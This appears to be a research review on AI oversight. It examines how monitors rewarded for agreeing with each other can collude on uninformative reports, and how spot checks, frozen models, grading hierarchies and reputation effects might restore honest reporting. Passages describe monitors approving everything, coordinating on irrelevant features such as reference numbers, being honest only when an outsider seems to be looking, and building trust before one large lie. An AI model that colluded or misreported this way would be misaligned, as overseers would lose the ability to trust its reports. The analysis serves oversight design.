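# Mixing Non-Strategic Checkers into AI Oversight to Break Collusion among Monitors

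## Why monitors that check each other can end up reporting nothing

A monitor is an AI system that checks a piece of work, such as a proposed change to a program, and reports whether the work is flawed. Overseers, the people or companies responsible for the work, use monitors because AI systems now produce more than people can read. An overseer who cannot grade every report may instead reward monitors for agreeing with one another, but the monitors can then settle on reports that carry no information, for instance by approving everything. One proposed remedy is to add non-strategic checkers, whose behaviour does not respond to rewards or to what the other checkers do, such as a model that no longer receives training or a person who re-examines a random sample of tasks. It is not yet clear whether such checkers can bring monitors back to honest reports, or how large a share of the oversight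 they would have to make up.

### Why the overseer lacks the true answers

The shortage of human reviewers' attention is clearest in software. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), AI-assisted programming has raised the number of proposed code changes beyond what human reviewers can handle, and one company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time the company set out to double the number of code changes per engineer, and roughly did so ten months after announcing the goal. The load on each human reviewer doubled too. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers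 increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later undid changes stayed flat, so the study measured no fall in quality.

Volume is one problem. Another is that strong supervision often does not exist for difficult tasks, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) points out. The obvious substitute, having one language model judge another, failed in the paper's tests when the judge was much smaller. Against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, a judge's scores predicted honesty worse than random guessing.

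An overseer may have to rely on untrusted monitors, which may misreport when it benefits them. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so if approving everything earns more, training can push a monitor towards doing that, even without a human motive. The overseer can't check every report against the true answer, since an overseer who had all the true answers wouldn't need monitors. That leaves peer comparison, which means rewarding a monitor according to how its report relates to other monitors' reports. Economists developed this idea, which they call peer prediction, for settings such as product reviews and student grading. For an AI monitor, the reward is a training reward. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, which describes research the foundation wants to fund, lists collusion among the risks that arise in populations of AI systems, for which oversight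 designed around single agents may not be enough.

### Honesty and silence in a worked example

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. Driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium, as is driving on the right in France, because a driver who switches sides alone does worse. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the participants will reach the useful one.

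In a simple example, two monitors report on a long run of tasks, 30% of which are flawed. For each task, a monitor earns a reward of 1 if its report matches the other monitor's and 0 otherwise. Examining a task reduces the monitor's reward by 0.05 and gives the right verdict 90% of the time, with errors independent between monitors. An honest monitor examines each task and reports its verdict. A silent monitor reports "fine" on every task without examining it.

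Two honest monitors match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After the cost of examining, each earns 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77. Two silent monitors always match and pay no cost, so each earns 1. For the mixed cases, note that an honest monitor reports "fine" on 66% of tasks: 63% that really are fine and 3% that are flawed but slipped past it. The average earnings per task are these:

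| A monitor that is… | …facing an honest monitor | …facing a silent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| honest | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| silent | 0.66 | 1.00 |

A monitor does better by being honest when its partner is honest (0.77 versus 0.66) and by being silent when its partner is silent (1.00 versus 0.61). Mutual honesty and mutual silence are therefore both equilibria. Mutual silence is an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that reports do not depend on the work being checked.

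Silence also earns the monitors more than honesty does. It Pareto dominates honesty, meaning that every monitor does at least as well under silence and at least one does better. The overseer is not a player in this game, and under silence every flawed task gets past it. The silent pair agrees 100% of the time and the honest pair only 82%, so an overseer who took agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the silent pair. Making examination free would not change which option pays the monitors more, because honesty would still earn 0.82, compared with 1 for silence.

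### Why a better payment rule does not settle it

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) shows that when pay depends on only one other report, there is always at least one report that everyone could give every time and earn more than by being honest, whatever the payment amounts. In its example, a customer reporting on a plumber earns $1.54 for a good report that matches another customer's, or $2.62 for a bad report that matches. Honesty is an equilibrium under these payments and earns about $1.40 on average. Customers who all report good service earn $1.54 every time, and customers who all report bad service earn $2.62. Honest customers earn less because even a good plumber has bad days, so their reports sometimes disagree.

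Uninformative equilibria exist under any scheme that only compares reports with each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) explain in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a participant has no reason to base its report on what it privately observed if nobody else does. A designer can still try to make these equilibria give low rewards. One family of rules subtracts from the reward the agreement expected by chance, given how often each monitor uses each report on other tasks. In the worked example, silent monitors would agree all the time by chance, so their reward under this rule is 1 − 1 = 0. Honest monitors would agree by chance on about 55% of tasks, so their reward is 0.82 − 0.55 − 0.05, or about 0.22.

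But suppose both monitors learn to report "flawed" whenever a task's reference number is odd. They agree on every task, use each report half the time, and examine nothing. Their reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice the reward for honesty. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied rules that base rewards only on reports and work without prior knowledge of how verdicts are distributed. They proved that no such rule can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if participants can easily see an irrelevant feature of each task, such as its reference number.

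Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, also describe a case where the whole group swaps the labels, reporting "flawed" for fine work and "fine" for flawed work. In the worked example, two monitors who do this match exactly as often as two honest ones and earn the same 0.77. Kong and Schoenebeck think this is unlikely in practice because it takes extreme coordination. Their own payment rule pays strictly more for honesty than for any other arrangement in which everyone follows the same strategy, except label-swapping. They still count the existence of multiple equilibria as one of two main reasons organisations seldom use peer prediction.

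Recent work on language models has the same limit. Qiu and colleagues score a model by how much its answer helps a small "expert" model predict another participant's answer, so an empty answer gets no reward. Used as a training reward, the scores restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through earlier training on deceptive answers. But their guarantee covers only a participant that deceives alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured honest answers when one participant deceived and deceptive answers when two or three did. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favoured honest answers when two participants deceived, and results were mixed when three did. Because the researchers had instructed the deceivers to deceive, the test shows what the scoring would reward but not whether models would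 start colluding on their own.

### What paid workers did

People do sometimes end up giving uninformative reports. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) describes the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction scheme, which used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the game's story, children call at a house on Halloween that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest gummy bears, or type B, where 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays each child by comparing the claims. The instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable.

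Workers played 20 or 30 rounds in fixed groups of three or four. They could not talk, and saw only a summary of the others' past claims. Each earned a dollar for taking part plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, between $0.10 and $1.50. The analysis covers 824 games, including 411 that single workers played alone for flat pay. To identify each worker's strategy, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from visible behaviour. A simpler classification gave almost identical results.

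In the first version, two matching claims of M&M's paid 1.50 and two matching claims of gummy bears paid 1.20, while honesty by everyone paid 0.91 on average. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. At most 5% of groups ended up honest. The researchers then paid 1.50 for either match, hoping that workers who couldn't communicate would fail to agree on one. By the end, 36% of groups had settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, and some workers said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately.

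Two further versions used four players and payment rules of a type that Jurca and Faltings had devised to prevent collusion. These rules pay most for agreeing with most of the other players but not all of them. One rule removed the equilibria in which everyone makes the same claim. More than half of the players then followed a strategy close to random, and none of the 103 groups reached the honest equilibrium. The other rule kept those equilibria but cut their pay to 0.15, against 0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of groups settled on a unanimous claim, but again none became honest. By comparison, two-thirds of the workers who played alone for a flat 0.90 a round told the truth throughout.

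That last figure needs the most care when applied to monitors. The workers already knew which sweet they had, so honesty took no extra effort, and the researchers suspect it was just the easiest thing to do. A monitor has to spend effort to learn its verdict, and on flat pay it would do better by not looking. The flat-pay workers, unlike the rest, also had no partners to watch. Fixed groups playing many rounds make tacit coordination easier, though monitors that train together for long periods may be in a similar setting. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three other trials of peer prediction in which participants reported truthfully. The experiment shows that strangers who cannot talk to each other can reach an uninformative equilibrium within 20 rounds, but it does not show how often AI monitors would.

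### Adding components that do not play

Proposals include three kinds of non-strategic component. A frozen model is no longer trained, so rewards can't reshape it. Running it on every task costs little, but it may be weaker than the monitors around it, and they can learn its habits because those stay fixed. In a human audit, a person re-examines randomly drawn tasks, which is slow and expensive and so covers only a small sample. An independently trained checker still makes mistakes, but its separate training never rewarded it for agreeing with the monitors it joins, so it has no incentive to go along with them.

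Each of these components can do two jobs. The first is to supply a trusted report, a verdict from a source known to be honest, though it may contain errors. The overseer then makes a spot check by comparing the monitor's report with the trusted report on a randomly chosen task and paying the monitor accordingly. (An audit is a spot check made by a person.) The second job is to serve as one of the peers, so that a monitor trying to match its partner's report sometimes has an honest partner without knowing it. People are better suited to spot checks because they can rarely review enough tasks to fill out a pool of peers. Frozen models and independently trained checkers can do either job, but the overseer needs good grounds for trusting their verdicts before using them in spot checks.

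Both jobs depend on monitors being unsure whether a partner is an honest component. Suppose that one partner in ten is an honest component and the rest are silent monitors. A monitor that can recognise the component will examine the task only when paired with it, stay silent otherwise, and earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.977. The component then changes nothing on 90% of the tasks. A monitor that cannot recognise it knows only the odds and has to choose one way of reporting for all ten partners. Silence now earns 0.966 and honesty 0.626, so silence still earns more at this share, but each added component narrows the gap. The uncertainty is greater still if monitors do not know whether the group contains any such component.

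The threshold share is the smallest share of spot checks or non-strategic components at which honest reporting is a monitor's best strategy. There are four competing views of how large it is and what it depends on. The first is that a small honest share can change every monitor's reports, because monitors that cannot tell which partners are honest must allow for the possibility that any of them is. The second is that nearly all of the effect comes from checking reports directly against trusted ones, and that comparing monitors with each other adds little. The third is that hidden differences between monitors matter more than their number, so a few checkers whose verdicts the rest cannot predict may achieve more than many copies of one model. Finally, sceptics expect capable AI systems to coordinate anyway, by working out when an outsider is looking and reporting honestly only then.

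## The view that a small honest share can change everyone's reports

If enough partners are honest to make honesty the better strategy, every self-interested monitor that cannot tell honest partners from the others has a reason to switch to honest reporting. Each switch gives the other monitors one more honest partner, so a few non-strategic checkers could lead many more monitors to report honestly. Experiments are needed to establish whether groups of AI agents actually behave this way, but economists have worked out a good deal about when to expect it.

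### Honest peers in the worked example

With one honest partner in ten, a silent monitor earned 0.966 per task and an honest one earned 0.626. To find the share of honest partners at which the two earn the same, let *h* be the proportion of partners that are non-strategic components, which examine every task and reach the right verdict 90% of the time. The other partners are silent. An honest monitor then earns 0.77*h* + 0.61(1 − *h*), and a silent one earns 0.66*h* + 1.00(1 − *h*). The two are equal at *h* = 0.78, so the threshold share is 78%, and an overseer who could supply that many honest checkers would have little need for the monitors.

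The share is high because the incentive to stay silent with a silent partner is stronger than the incentive to be honest with an honest one. Honesty is worth 0.11 more than silence when the partner is honest, but 0.39 less when the partner is silent, so it takes about three and a half honest partners to outweigh each silent one.

The overseer can lower the threshold share by paying more for matching "flawed" verdicts. Silent monitors never say "flawed", so only monitors that sometimes do can earn the larger reward. Two honest monitors both say "flawed" on 25% of tasks and "fine" on 57%. If the overseer pays 10 for a "flawed" match and still pays 1 for a "fine" match, an honest monitor with an honest partner earns 0.57 + 2.50 − 0.05 = 3.02. The threshold share against silent partners drops to about 14%.

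However, the new payments reward a different uninformative strategy, which is to say "flawed" every time. If all monitors do this, each earns 10 per task, while a single monitor that returned to honest work would earn 3.35, so always saying "flawed" is an equilibrium. Honesty no longer is, because a monitor with an honest partner earns 3.40 by always saying "flawed" and only 3.02 by being honest. Monitors that had abandoned silence for honesty would switch again once about 62% of partners were honest, because always saying "flawed" would then pay better.

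With a payment of 5, honesty remains an equilibrium, and the threshold share of honest partners is 26% if the others stay silent but 98% if they always say "flawed". A payment of about 1.27 guards equally well against both habits but requires 69% of partners to be honest. Raising a fixed reward therefore lowers the threshold against silence and raises it against false reports of flaws, so a small honest share is enough only when the overseer knows which lie to expect.

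### Replacing some comparisons with trusted reports

Jurca and Faltings, in *Eliminating Undesired Equilibrium Points from Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), asked a similar question about customer feedback. Customers use a service one after another, and each earns a payment that depends on how their report compares with another customer's. With probability *q*, the report used for comparison comes from a trusted source. If *q* is 1, honesty is the only equilibrium, because every customer is trying to match an honest report whatever the rest do. Trusted reports are expensive, so the aim is to find the lowest *q* that keeps honesty the only equilibrium.

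They first looked for the lowest *q* that leaves honesty as the only equilibrium, but found the problem very hard to solve in general. They settled for a weaker condition, that no other equilibrium has a higher payoff than honesty. They justify this by arguing that rational participants will choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

One of the two payment rules they studied pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, like the worked example. For a customer who has just had bad service, let *a* be the probability that another customer's honest report would also be bad. In an honest group, this customer earns *a* on average. In a group that always says "good", the customer earns 1 − *qa* on average, because the reports match unless the comparison report is trusted and bad. Honesty pays at least as well once *q* reaches (1 − *a*)/*a*. The same calculation for a customer who has had good service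 gives a second minimum for *q*, and the threshold is the larger of the two. When experiences agree closely, for example when a web service's failures come in runs, *a* is near 1 and the threshold is near zero.

In the worked example, an honest monitor that has reached a "flawed" verdict expects another honest monitor to agree 74% of the time. Ignoring the cost of examining, the formula gives a threshold of 36%. This threshold applies after a "flawed" verdict, when a monitor gives up the most by staying silent. Averaged over all tasks, a silent group earns more than an honest one until *q* reaches 53%, and a monitor inside a silent group has no reason to break from it on its own until *q* reaches 68%. Much of the gap between these thresholds depends on the assumption that participants settle on the best-paying equilibrium. The Halloween game on Mechanical Turk gives some reason to doubt this,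 since no group became honest even when honesty paid far more than unanimous claims.

The other rule, due to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, pays each report according to how well it predicts the next one. This rule needs a large share of trusted reports. With a service that is either good or bad, and experiences that mislead 10% of the time, 60 to 80% of comparisons must use a trusted report. The range is 50 to 80% with three types of service, and about 40 to 81% in the cases Jurca and Faltings computed for four to six types. They observed that trusted reports are good at removing one lying strategy at a time but cannot remove them all at once.

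A small share can still be enough because this second rule lets the overseer use a trusted report more than once. If 100 customers report on the same service, the overseer can compare all of them with a single trusted report, so even if 80% of comparisons must use a trusted report, the overseer needs less than one per hundred customers. The customers have to wait for payment until all the reports are in, and the trusted report may go out of date if the service changes. The larger obstacle for AI oversight is that the saving depends on many monitors examining the same task. The worked example has only two, and a trusted report on each task would already give the overseer the answer it wanted.

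Jurca (2007), in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, proposed a further saving, which is to buy trusted reports when a new service enters the market and then stop. Once customers report honestly, each has a reason to continue until a sizeable group colludes, and newcomers do the same. If this held for monitors, the honest share would matter mostly at the start of training. The argument depends on the operator noticing when a large coalition forms, which is difficult without trusted reports because a coalition that agrees on everything looks much like an honest group.

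### When any positive share is enough

*Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* (Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2020) gives the strongest result for this view. It considers a web service that has promised its customers refunds for slow responses. The refund grows with the share of customers who report a slow response, so every customer gains by reporting one, even falsely. The platform adds a side payment that depends on whether a customer's report matches that of a randomly chosen customer of the same service. If the reports match, the customer receives *C*(1/*R* − 1), where *C* is a constant the platform chooses and *R* is the frequency with which the other customers use that report across all services. Matching on a rare report therefore pays a great deal. If the reports differ, the customer loses *C*.

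Goel and colleagues proved that if any nonzero fraction of customers always tells the truth, and all the others always report a slow response, then a customer does best by reporting honestly, provided the constant is large enough. It is then no longer an equilibrium for all the others to complain falsely. Neither the platform nor the customers need to know who the honest customers are, and customers only need to believe that some exist.

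The worked example shows why the size of the honest share barely affects an honest monitor's average earnings. With the constant set to 1, and with 1% of partners honest and 99% silent, "flawed" makes up 0.34% of all reports, so a match on it earns about 293. An honest monitor gets such a match on one task in 400 and earns about 0.35 per task on average, after the cost of examining. A silent monitor averages zero, as does one that always says "flawed". Halving the honest share makes the winning matches half as frequent but about twice as valuable, so the average stays almost the same. Because the payment adjusts to the frequency of each report, it avoids the problem with a fixed reward of 10.

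Honesty has the higher expected reward, but the rewards are uneven. The honest monitor reports "flawed" on 34% of tasks, and nearly every time it loses 1 because its partner is silent. The gain of 293 is so rare that honesty looks like a losing strategy for hundreds of tasks in a row. A monitor that calculates its expected reward would switch to honesty, but one that learns by trial and error might abandon honesty before it receives the gain. The theorem is about best responses and does not cover how participants learn.

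The proof also assumes that observations take only two values, that one customer's slow response makes another's more likely, that the services look alike to a customer beforehand, and that the platform has a reasonable estimate of how closely experiences agree. Most importantly, the theorem removes only one lying equilibrium, in which every strategic customer makes the same complaint. Monitors that report "flawed" for odd reference numbers use both reports equally often, so neither is rare and the rule pays them almost 1 per task. By the same arithmetic as before, about 68% of partners would have to be honest before a monitor gained by leaving that scheme.

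Goel and colleagues estimated the cost of their payments by running simulations on measurements that 339 users had made of 5,825 web services, with honest shares of 10% and 20%. The platform's savings approached the theoretical maximum as the number of customers grew. The simulated customers followed strategies the researchers assigned, so the simulations did not test whether real people would respond to the payments.

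### Passing honesty down a hierarchy

A small honest share can also work indirectly, through the participants it keeps honest. In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015) studied students who grade each other's homework. In some real classes, these students had started giving everyone full marks. In the paper's simplest scheme, the instructor grades a random fraction *p* of the submissions. Students lose points according to the squared difference between the grade they gave and the instructor's grade. If the instructor has not graded the submission, the average of the other students' grades is used instead.

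Suppose everyone gives 10 to work that deserves 5, and *p* is 10%. A student then loses the fewest points by giving 9.5, a tenth of the way towards the truth. Once everyone gives 9.5, the best grade to give is 9.05, and the gap from the deserved grade keeps shrinking by a tenth each time. If grading took no effort, any *p* above zero would leave honest grading as the only equilibrium. A monitor that can say only "fine" or "flawed" can't move partway like this, which helps to explain why the worked example has a high threshold while grades in the classroom shift gradually. An overseer might do better to ask monitors for a probability that the work is flawed.

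Because grading takes effort, *p* cannot fall below a minimum, so the instructor's work grows with the class. To avoid this, de Alfaro and colleagues arranged the graders in a tree, with the instructor at the top and each student assigned a supervisor in the layer above. The supervisor and student grade one submission in common, and the student's penalty depends on how far apart their grades are. Supervisors do the same job as everyone else, and students do not know which of their submissions the supervisor has also graded.

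The proof goes down the tree one layer at a time. The instructor grades honestly by assumption. Students in the top layer lose least by grading honestly, because any submission they grade may be the one the instructor also grades. The next layer then has honest supervisors and faces the same choice, as does every layer below, so honest grading is the only equilibrium. If each grader has ten students below, three layers hold 1,110 students who write more than 11,000 reviews, while the instructor writes only ten. Even the reference-number scheme fails here, because the top layer gains nothing from joining it.

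The result still holds when honest monitoring takes effort, but the condition changes. If each supervisor has *K* students, the penalty for a caught lie must exceed *K* times the effort that lying saves. In the worked example, a monitor under an honest supervisor gains 0.16 in matches by being honest and spends 0.05 in effort. If the supervisor shares only one task in ten, the gain per task falls to 0.016, and the overseer must reward each match a little over three times as much to make examining worthwhile.

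The instructor in this example writes less than 0.1% of the reviews, which is enough only because every report might be compared with an honest one. The scheme comes close to the rival claim that direct spot checks need a smaller share than honest peers do. If one supervisor falls silent, whether through error or because it doubts its own supervisor, the monitors directly below it do better by falling silent too, and the failure can spread through that whole branch. The classroom results that de Alfaro and colleagues report come from the simpler scheme, so only the proof supports the tree scheme.

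### Reputation in repeated games

Another body of theory requires even fewer honest participants, because the others have time to learn. It began with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

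Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt overturns this reasoning, as Mailath (2007) explains in *Reputation Effects*. Suppose each player thinks there is some chance, however small, that the other is a machine-like player who cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. If the game is long enough, rational players will cooperate in the early rounds, and both will cooperate in nearly all rounds. This holds even if neither player is actually machine-like.

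Levine and Fudenberg (1989) turned this into a general bound in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each care only about the present round. The opponents think the long-lived player may be committed, meaning that it always acts the same way whatever the others do. Mailath gives the example of a firm that chooses between high and low effort while customers choose between an expensive and a cheap product. If customers are sure the firm is not committed, there is an equilibrium in which it makes low effort forever, customers buy the cheap product, and the firm earns 1 per round. If customers think the firm may be committed to high effort, a sufficiently patient firm cannot earn much less than 2 per round in any equilibrium, because it could always choose high effort and wait for customers to catch on.

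*Reputation* (Manea, 2016), written for students at MIT, gives a short argument that determines how long the wait lasts. Suppose monitors believe there is a 1% chance that a partner is committed to honesty. Before each round, they expect an honest report with probability *x*, which includes the chance that a strategic partner will be honest this time. If the report is honest, Bayes' rule divides the 1% by *x* to give their new belief that the partner is committed, because a committed partner was certain to be honest. An honest report that they gave a 50% chance doubles the belief, and one that they were certain of leaves it unchanged.

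After *t* honest reports, the belief is 0.01/(*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *xₜ*). No probability can exceed 1, so the product in the denominator can never fall below 0.01. With the threshold from the worked example, a monitor prefers honesty when it expects honesty with a probability above 78%. Each round in which the monitors expect honesty with a probability of 78% or less multiplies the product by at most 0.78, so the number of such rounds cannot exceed ln 0.01/ln 0.78, or about 18.5. After at most 18 such rounds, the monitors expect honesty firmly enough to be honest themselves.

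The doubtful rounds need not come first or in a row. The monitors come to expect the partner to act as if it were committed, but they need not conclude that it is. The result is so favourable to a small share because the limit depends on the logarithm of the prior belief. The limit is 9 rounds with a prior belief of 10% and 27 with 0.1%, so making honest participants a hundred times rarer only triples it.

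How much the wait matters depends on how patient the long-lived player is. If a reward in the next round is worth 99% of the same reward now, the first 18 rounds carry about 17% of the game's total value. The player is guaranteed at least its worst payoff from acting honestly on that 17%, and at least the full value of its reputation on the other 83%. This guarantee applies to the player's payoff. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) studied a separate question, how often the player takes the committed action.

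Jurca applied the bound to honest reporting, using the example of a pizzeria that can save money by delivering late and customers who lose a little by complaining. If the pizzeria believes 20% of customers always complain truthfully, it will deliver late to the same customer at most three times to test whether that customer complains. If it believes 40% do, it will deliver late at most once. Ordinary customers can benefit by complaining just as the always-truthful ones would. However, a single mistaken report ruins a customer's reputation for honesty in this model, which is a concern for monitors that are wrong on one task in ten.

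### Where the reputation argument weakens

A player builds the reputation that gives it the highest payoff, and under plain peer comparison that is a reputation for silence. A strategic monitor would imitate an honest component only if the payment rule made honesty worth more, as the rule that subtracts chance agreement does. The effect also depends on which commitments the other players think are possible. Mailath notes that little changes in the firm's game if customers suspect only a commitment to low effort, and MIT's lecture slides *Reputation Effects* (2024) cite an earlier finding that a suitably chosen committed type can support a wide range of payoffs.

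A frozen model that really is honest would earn a reputation for honesty under any payment rule. But a monitor that has learnt to expect honesty from one particular partner has, in effect, recognised that partner. It can be honest with that partner and silent with the rest, which brings back the problem of recognisable components. For honesty to spread further, the reputation has to apply to partners in general, so the monitors must not be able to keep track of which partner is which.

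The bound also relies on opponents who do not plan ahead. Monitors that train together for a long time may both be patient, and a patient monitor could stay silent for many rounds, hoping its partner gives in first. It may also never learn how its partner would have responded to actions it did not try. Celentani (1996) recovered a bound for patient opponents by assuming that the player with the reputation sees the opponent's actions only through noise. The noise occasionally triggers each reward and punishment in that player's strategy, so the opponent learns about all of them.

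Reputations wear away when opponents see only an imperfect sign of what a player did, such as a meal that is more likely to be good if the cook took trouble. A strategic player can then slack occasionally without immediate exposure. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that, under general conditions, the opponents still eventually learn what kind of player they face, and play then settles into an equilibrium of the game without doubt about the player's type. Mailath and Samuelson (2015), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, therefore describe the lower bound on the player's payoff as irrelevant in the long run. Monitors observe each other through this kind of noise, since a "fine" report may come from careful work or from none. The result is less damaging for a non-strategic component than for its imitators, because the others eventually learn that the component is honest.

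Monitors can also report honestly to build trust that they exploit later. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy of the person receiving the advice. An enemy can gain by giving accurate advice while little is at stake, then using the resulting trust to tell one large lie. If monitors became honest after a few honest components were added, an overseer would not know from this alone how they would report on the most important task.

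### A few honest senders in communication games

Reputation takes many rounds to build, but a small chance of honesty can also matter in a single exchange. In the standard model of strategic communication, an informed sender chooses a message, and a receiver with somewhat different interests chooses how to act. The model always has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, which resembles silence among monitors. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, added a chance that the sender simply tells the truth and a chance that the receiver believes whatever it hears. As both chances shrink towards zero, the equilibria in which higher messages go with higher values of what the sender knows approach a most informative equilibrium of the original game. Even a very small honest share can therefore determine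 which equilibrium the players reach.

The most informative equilibrium may still fall well short of the whole truth, because the sender's interests differ from the receiver's. In the limit, senders use only the top messages, as if every reference letter called its subject either excellent or outstanding. A receiver who understands this inflation loses nothing by it. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, likewise found that language becomes inflated when some receivers may be naive, and that the naive ones are deceived. An overseer who took monitors' reports at face value would be deceived in the same way. Chen's senders also care about what the receiver does and are not rewarded for agreeing with one another, so the model leaves out the reward that makes silence attractive to monitors.

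## The view that direct checks do the work

In the worked example, honest components had to make up 78% of a monitor's partners before the monitor gained by reporting honestly instead of staying silent. An overseer who knows which partners are components needs far fewer of them. Suppose a monitor still earns 1 for matching a component, but earns a flat amount, whatever it reports, when its partner is another monitor. Honesty then gains the monitor 0.16 per comparison with a component and costs it 0.05 per task, so the monitor gains from honesty once components supply 31% of the comparisons. The required share is lower, with equally accurate components, because the overseer no longer rewards monitors for agreeing with each other.

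Supporters of the second view think that, in general, spot checks supply nearly all of the incentive to be honest, and peer comparison adds little to it or weakens it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown made the main argument for this view in a 2016 paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

### Why cheap signals defeat peer comparison

Earlier designers of payment rules had assumed that each participant learns only one thing about each item, their honest verdict on it. Gao and colleagues objected that a student grading an essay can also see its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. These features may be weak evidence of quality, but graders can observe them with almost no effort and will agree about them. In the paper's model, each participant can obtain a useful signal with effort or a useless one without any, and everyone who looks at the useless signal sees the same thing.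 For monitors, the useless signal might be a task's reference number or the length of a code change.

Their first theorem shows that if a rule bases payments only on reports, without information about how honest verdicts are distributed, it can't make honesty the best-paid equilibrium in every setting. This is because the rule can't distinguish honest verdicts from reports of some other signal. There may be two patterns of signals that participants would report faithfully under the rule, where the first pays everyone at least as much as the second and pays someone more. If so, in a setting where honest verdicts follow the second pattern and a useless feature follows the first, reporting the useless feature is an equilibrium that pays better than honesty. If no such pair of patterns exists, honesty doesn't Pareto dominate reports of the useless feature.

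The second theorem also accounts for effort, and it needs only one case, in which the honest verdicts and the useless feature follow exactly the same pattern. The rule then rewards both equally, but only the verdicts take effort, so every participant prefers to report the feature.

Both theorems show that each rule fails in some setting, but not how common those settings are. An overseer who knew the distribution of honest verdicts in advance could also use a rule the theorems don't cover, although Gao and colleagues consider such knowledge extremely unrealistic. The bad settings look likely for AI monitors, because two monitors that read the same file see exactly the same file name, while their honest verdicts will sometimes differ.

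### The threshold for spot checks alone

The alternative is to pay for accuracy on the tasks that the overseer checks and a flat amount on the rest. Let *p* be the share of tasks that receive a spot check, *W* the flat payment and *c* the cost of examining a task. Let *H* be the average reward that an honest monitor earns in a spot check, and *L* the average reward for the best report it could make without examining the task. An honest monitor earns *pH* + (1 − *p*)*W* − *c*, and one that makes no effort earns *pL* + (1 − *p*)*W*. The flat payment appears in both, so it cancels, and the two are equal when

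*p* = *c* / (*H* − *L*).

The threshold share is therefore the cost of effort divided by the extra accuracy reward that effort earns. In the worked example, suppose a spot check reveals the truth and pays 1 for a correct report. An honest monitor is right on 90% of tasks, while a silent one is right on the 70% that are fine, so effort adds 0.20 to the expected reward from a spot check. With an effort cost of 0.05, the threshold share is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

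This calculation does not depend on the other monitors, so above a 25% share, honesty earns the most whatever they do. The same share is enough to deter every uninformative strategy, because the best of them, always saying "fine", earns 0.70 per check. Reporting "flawed" for odd reference numbers earns 0.50, and always saying "flawed" earns 0.30. Gao and colleagues report that their peer-grading system, which uses this kind of reward, worked well in a large class over three years.

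If only 10% of tasks were flawed, however, a silent monitor would be right 90% of the time, as often as an honest one, and no share of spot checks would make effort worthwhile. The scoring that Gao and colleagues use in their proofs avoids this problem. It rewards a monitor for matching the trusted report on the checked task, then subtracts 1 if the monitor's report on one task matches the trusted report on a different task. A silent monitor then scores zero on average, however rare the flaws are. The threshold share of spot checks is then 35% when 10% of tasks are flawed, and 15% when 30% are.

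### How peer comparison raises the threshold

An overseer might hope to do better by using peer comparison, instead of a flat payment, on the tasks that get no spot check. With the original reward of 1 for a match, the average rewards before the cost of examining are these:

| | Spot check | Honest partner | Silent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest monitor | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Silent monitor | 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

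A group of monitors that are all honest earns 0.20 more on each checked task than a group that are all silent, and 0.18 less on each unchecked task. It also loses 0.05 to effort on every task. If *p* is the share of tasks checked, the honest group earns more overall only when 0.20*p* exceeds 0.18(1 − *p*) + 0.05, which requires checks on 61% of tasks. Silence is still an equilibrium at that share, because a monitor that becomes honest while its partners stay silent loses 0.34 on each unchecked task. It gains by switching only when the share reaches 72%.

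With flat payments the condition was that 0.20*p* exceed 0.05. Peer comparison adds another term to what spot checks have to outweigh, which is the basis of the paper's third theorem. The theorem applies when, with no spot checks and no cost of effort, reporting the useless signal is an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as much as honesty and someone more. In that case, a scheme that mixes spot checks with peer comparison needs at least as large a share of checks to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as spot checks alone need to make honesty best whatever the others do. Spot checks alone therefore give a stronger guarantee with no more checking. Gao and colleagues showed that payment rules from a dozen earlier papers meet the theorem's condition, including every rule they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the distribution.

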